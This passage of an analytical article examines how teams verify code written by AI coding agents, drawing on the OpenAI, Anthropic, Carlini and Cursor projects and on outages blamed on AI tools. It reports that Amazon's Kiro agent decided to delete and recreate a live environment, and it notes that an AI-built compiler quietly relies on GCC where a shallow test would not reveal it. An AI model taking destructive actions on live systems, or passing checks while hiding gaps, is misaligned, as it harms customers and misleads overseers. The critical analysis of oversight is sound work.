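The studies also don't track whether the merged code becomes harder to change. The copied discount rule would count as a success in all of them. It adds a few lines and a pull request, a reviewer approves it, and it resolves an issue without causing a bug report. If it later leads to a wrong price, nothing in the data connects the fault to the original change. The studies of public repositories measure complexity directly, but contain little data on how much work the code delivers or how carefully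 people reviewed it.

A large firm could connect the two by recording which pull request caused each production failure, whether an agent wrote it, and whether a person reviewed it. Suppose 1% of human-reviewed agent changes cause a failure and the firm wants to know whether the rate doubles without human review. It would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. The firm should choose at random which low-risk changes skip human review, because engineers would pick the ones that look safest. To measure maintainability, it could have agents repeat a fixed set of typical tasks on a copy of the codebase every few months, using the same model each time, and record whether the tasks take more steps or fail more often.

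## Reports from codebases written mostly by agents

The OpenAI team whose product contains only code written by Codex started work in late August 2025. Lopopolo reports that five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The number of engineers directing the work grew from three to seven during that time. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. The team estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

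That is about 670 lines per pull request. Each engineer merged an average of 3.5 pull requests a day, so reviewing everything would have meant reading over 2,300 lines a day per engineer. Nobody can do that carefully for months, so most of the feedback signals had to come from sources other than human code review.

### Fixed layers and checks that explain the repair

The team divided each area of the product into six layers: data types, configuration, data access, business rules, runtime and user interface. Code in each layer may use code from earlier layers but not later ones. Services that every layer needs, such as login, go through one separate interface. Codex wrote automatic checks that enforce these rules and others on naming, logging and file size. Lopopolo notes that companies usually put off such a strict structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but considers it an early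 requirement when agents write the code.

In the order service, `order_total` would belong with the business rules and the checkout page with the user interface. Suppose one agent writes a discount rule into the checkout page, and a second agent needs the same rule for invoices, which belong with the business rules. If the second agent imports the rule from the checkout page, the check fails because invoice code may not use anything from that page. If the error message only identified the import as forbidden, the agent might copy the rule into the invoice code, which would pass the check but create a duplicate. The agent is less likely to do this if the message also includes an instruction to move the rule into the business layer and use it from both places.

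The team first put all its guidance for agents in one large file. Agents missed important rules in it, and people stopped keeping it up to date. The team now uses a file of about 100 lines to point agents to more detailed documents, and a scheduled agent looks for documents that no longer match the code. The team keeps plans for complex work in the codebase, with a log of decisions that later agents can read.

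### What the agents can observe

As the amount of code grew, people could not test the product fast enough, so the team let agents operate its interface in a browser and read its logs. Given a bug report, Codex can reproduce the bug, record a video of it, write a fix, use the application to confirm the fix, and record a second video. A person can check two short videos much faster than several hundred changed lines, but the videos show only the case the agent chose to record.

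Agents also review one another's changes, but Lopopolo gives no figures on what these reviews catch or miss.

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, writes in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026) that the measures Lopopolo describes all aim at maintainable code, and that the account lacks any verification of what the product does. The second claim seems slightly too strong, since the agents do confirm fixes in the running application. But code that produces a wrong price would still pass every rule about layers and naming, and Lopopolo doesn't report how many defects reached users or how good the tests are.

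Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. There was no comparison team, so the tenfold saving is the team's own guess. Pull requests per engineer rose as the team grew, which is the best sign that decay had not yet slowed the work, but better tools or smaller tasks could also explain the increase.

### From Friday clean-ups to scheduled agents

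At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code Codex had written. An average week had about 70 merged pull requests, so agents could copy a bad pattern introduced on Monday into dozens of changes before the Friday cleanup.

The team replaced the Friday sessions with a set of written principles and agents that run in the background. One principle is to use shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Another is to check the shape of incoming data instead of guessing it. The agents regularly look for code that breaks a principle and open a small pull request for each repair. A person can review most of these in under a minute, after which they merge automatically.

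The principles give each clean-up a definite end, unlike the open-ended refactoring requests described earlier. A principle can still be wrong in a particular case, and a reviewer who spends less than a minute may miss the error. If the shop did want separate thresholds for members, an agent enforcing shared helpers might merge two rules that should have stayed separate.

The background agents also update a document that grades each product area and each layer. The grades can direct clean-up work to the weakest parts, but they are poor evidence that the code is good, because agents are grading agents' work and Lopopolo doesn't report any comparison with human grades.

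### When few blocking checks make sense

Lopopolo argues that having few blocking checks is justified because changes arrive quickly, but would be irresponsible where they arrive slowly. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change.

A rough calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to review a change, and one review in 20 finds a fault. Finding each fault then takes five hours of human time. If an agent can repair the same fault after the merge with ten minutes of someone's attention, the review is a bad use of time. If the fault would charge a thousand customers the wrong price, the five hours are well spent. The value of review therefore depends as much on the consequences of correcting a fault late as on the number of changes. OpenAI's product was an internal beta with some outside testers, so most mistakes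 were probably easy to undo.

A team can apply the same reasoning to each part of its code. The shop could let changes to the layout of help pages merge after automatic checks alone, but require a person to approve changes to prices or stored customer data.

Lopopolo says that nobody yet knows how the structure of a fully agent-written system holds up over years, and warns against assuming that the results apply to projects without a similar investment in tools.

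### A mathematical proof with a nearly perfect check

Anthropic has used agents on a project where a computer can decide whether the work is correct. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. To formalise a proof means to rewrite it in such detail that a program can check every step. Anthropic published the first complete formalisation in September 2026, written in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a second one, from November:

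| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text generated | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Human direction | Occasional priorities | None during the run |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs | A shared database, with one lead agent and 999 helpers |

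The November agents had a considerable head start. They received a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results already proved in the first project. They also used a newer model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a thousand agents with general tools work better than dozens on a specialised platform.

Retries do not add false proofs when a proof checker makes the decision, so letting agents merge their own work is much safer. The November agents merged theirs through a grader on the shared codebase.

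The project needed more than a nearly perfect check. In Anthropic's early attempts, the agents proved some results but then lost track of each other's work and stopped collaborating effectively. Prove2Me solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so agents could see which were ready to prove. Agents could also waste time trying to prove false statements. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones.

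### What the checker leaves open

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its axioms, the assumptions a proof starts from. Someone still has to confirm that the conclusion is the intended one. For the September proof, a separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Ordinary software rarely has an existing statement to compare against. A proof that `member_total` takes 5% off `order_total` would be valid even if the shop wanted to give members 6%.

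The axioms need checking too, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows. The security company found an operation on text for which Lean's two ways of running code gave different answers. It used the contradiction to write a very short false proof of the theorem, which Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The fault was outside Lean's core, and the false proof depended on an extra axiom that treats the output of Lean's compiler as correct. Anthropic's September proof uses only the three standard axioms, so this fault does not affect it. A team that relies on Lean can have its acceptance rule reject any proof that uses an axiom not on an approved list.

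Lean does not measure whether people can read a proof or build on it. It accepted both a proof of 13 million lines and one about a seventh as long. Anthropic says the longer proof is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The longer proof contains about 533,000 supporting results local to individual files, so other mathematicians would probably have to rework many of them before using them elsewhere.

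Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, compiled the September proof and confirmed that it is valid. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, reports that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine, and that moving between files could be slow. Buzzard still plans to add the main concepts to Mathlib and write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof. But he also told Anthropic that such machine-written proofs are now robust enough to build on. Building on machine-written work is easier for proofs than for most software because a proved theorem stays true, and nobody has to revise it when requirements change.

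### A compiler and a browser

Two projects from early 2026 had weaker checks. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

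Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that hundreds of agents at Cursor worked simultaneously on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* explains more of what went wrong. Cursor never intended outsiders to use the browser, and the company's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

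| Project | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | New features often broke old ones | Automatic checks on new commits |
| Compiler | All 16 agents worked on the same Linux bug | Comparison with an existing compiler, to find separate bugs |
| Compiler | Agents rewrote functions that already existed | One agent merged duplicates |
| Browser | 20 agents sharing a task list achieved as much as one to three | Planning agents gave tasks to workers |
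| Browser | An agent that checked and merged all work became a bottleneck | Workers merged their own changes |
| Browser | One small error could halt everyone | Commits could contain small errors |
| Browser | Some code leaked memory or froze | Time limits and tools to manage resources |
| Browser | The first design could not grow into a full browser | More precise instructions in later runs |

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, since agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. For Linux, the main signal came from GCC, an established compiler. A script compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the randomly chosen files were fine. If it failed, further rounds narrowed down which files caused the failure, so each agent could work on a different bug. Some pairs of files failed only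 in combination and needed a further search.

To save time, each agent by default ran its own random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. With a 10% sample, an agent that breaks a single test has a one in ten chance of noticing. Sixteen of these samples together would include the broken test about 81% of the time, but another agent would then see the failure and have to work out which agent caused it. A team that uses quick samples during the work should still run the full suite before merging.

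Even with the new checks, Carlini could not remove several of the compiler's limitations, because fixes and new features still frequently broke what already worked. The compiler's code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs is too large, so it calls GCC for that stage. Linux does start, so a test that checked only for that would not reveal the use of GCC. The compiled programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off, although one agent had the job of making them efficient.

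Carlini rates the code as reasonable but far below an expert's. The compiler specialist Chris Lattner reviewed it independently and called it a "competent textbook implementation" (quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*). This is some evidence that agents can give a program a sound structure in two weeks when it is a well-understood kind of program with decades of published designs.

### Stricter checks in one project, looser in the other

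Unlike Carlini, who made it harder to commit a change that broke something, Lin made it easier. The browser's agents made up to 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, if 1% of commits contained an error, a new error would appear every six minutes. When Cursor required every commit to be fully correct, many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix the same error and overwrote each other's work. Once Cursor allowed small errors, other agents soon fixed them, and Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin suggests keeping a separate branch where an agent regularly fixes the remaining errors before a release.

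A looser rule can work as long as agents repair errors at least as fast as they add them. Agents seem to have kept up in the browser project, though Lin gives no figures for the error rate, and they may have fallen behind late in the compiler project. A team can check this by running the full test suite on the main branch every hour and plotting the number of failures. If the number keeps rising, the rule is too loose. The plot would not measure structural decay, and neither project lasted long enough to show whether decay would have slowed later work.

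The browser's early design was also unsuitable, despite the steady error rate. Lin blames the initial instructions, which the agents followed closely. In a later run, the agents split the code into many separate packages. The program was badly broken at first, but the agents got it working again within a few days and then spent much less time waiting for code to compile. An outage like that is acceptable in an experiment, but a shop that takes orders all day would have to do the same work on a separate copy of its software.

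Cursor also had agents replace the framework behind its own editor's interface. The migration took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. It passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. One person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 17 working weeks to read just the added lines. Splitting the migration into parts that merge separately would not reduce the amount of code to review, but it would let reviewers find a repeated mistake before the agents had made it everywhere.

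### Outages linked to AI tools

Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI all sell coding agents and chose which of their projects to describe. Failures at companies that use agents are more likely to become public through journalists, and the companies often dispute the cause.

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage that the Financial Times attributed to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had misconfigured the access permissions. It said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and denied a second outage that the newspaper had reported.

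Both explanations can be true, because an agent with too many permissions can do more damage when it makes a bad decision. If the newspaper's description is right, the agent acted directly on a live system, so tests and reviews of pull requests could not have stopped it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document, seen by the Financial Times, that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, in which an engineer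 followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

By Amazon's account, the feedback signals for code were not at fault. OpenAI's scheduled search for outdated documents addresses this kind of problem. A person who reads old instructions can make the same mistake. Roytburg reports that a senior Amazon executive also told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

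A series of outages in November 2026 raised similar suspicions. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI did play a part in some of them, because companies were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and some of the fixes caused failures. This doesn't mean that agents wrote the fixes. According to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. The company traced it to a bug in a fix released in July, which went unnoticed for over three months because it appeared only under a certain kind of load.

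None of these cases clearly shows an agent's code passing the checks and then causing an outage. The junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed did blame AI-generated commits for outages, but that is one person's account. Companies also have reasons to blame a person or a setting instead of a tool they sell or have told their staff to use.

As agents write more code, outages linked to their code will become common even if it is no worse than people's. If agents make 80% of a company's changes and those changes fail as often as people's do, about 80% of the outages caused by changes will involve agents' code. To tell whether agents' changes are riskier, a company has to compare agents' and people's failure rates on changes of similar difficulty. Neither Amazon's statements nor the press reports give those rates.
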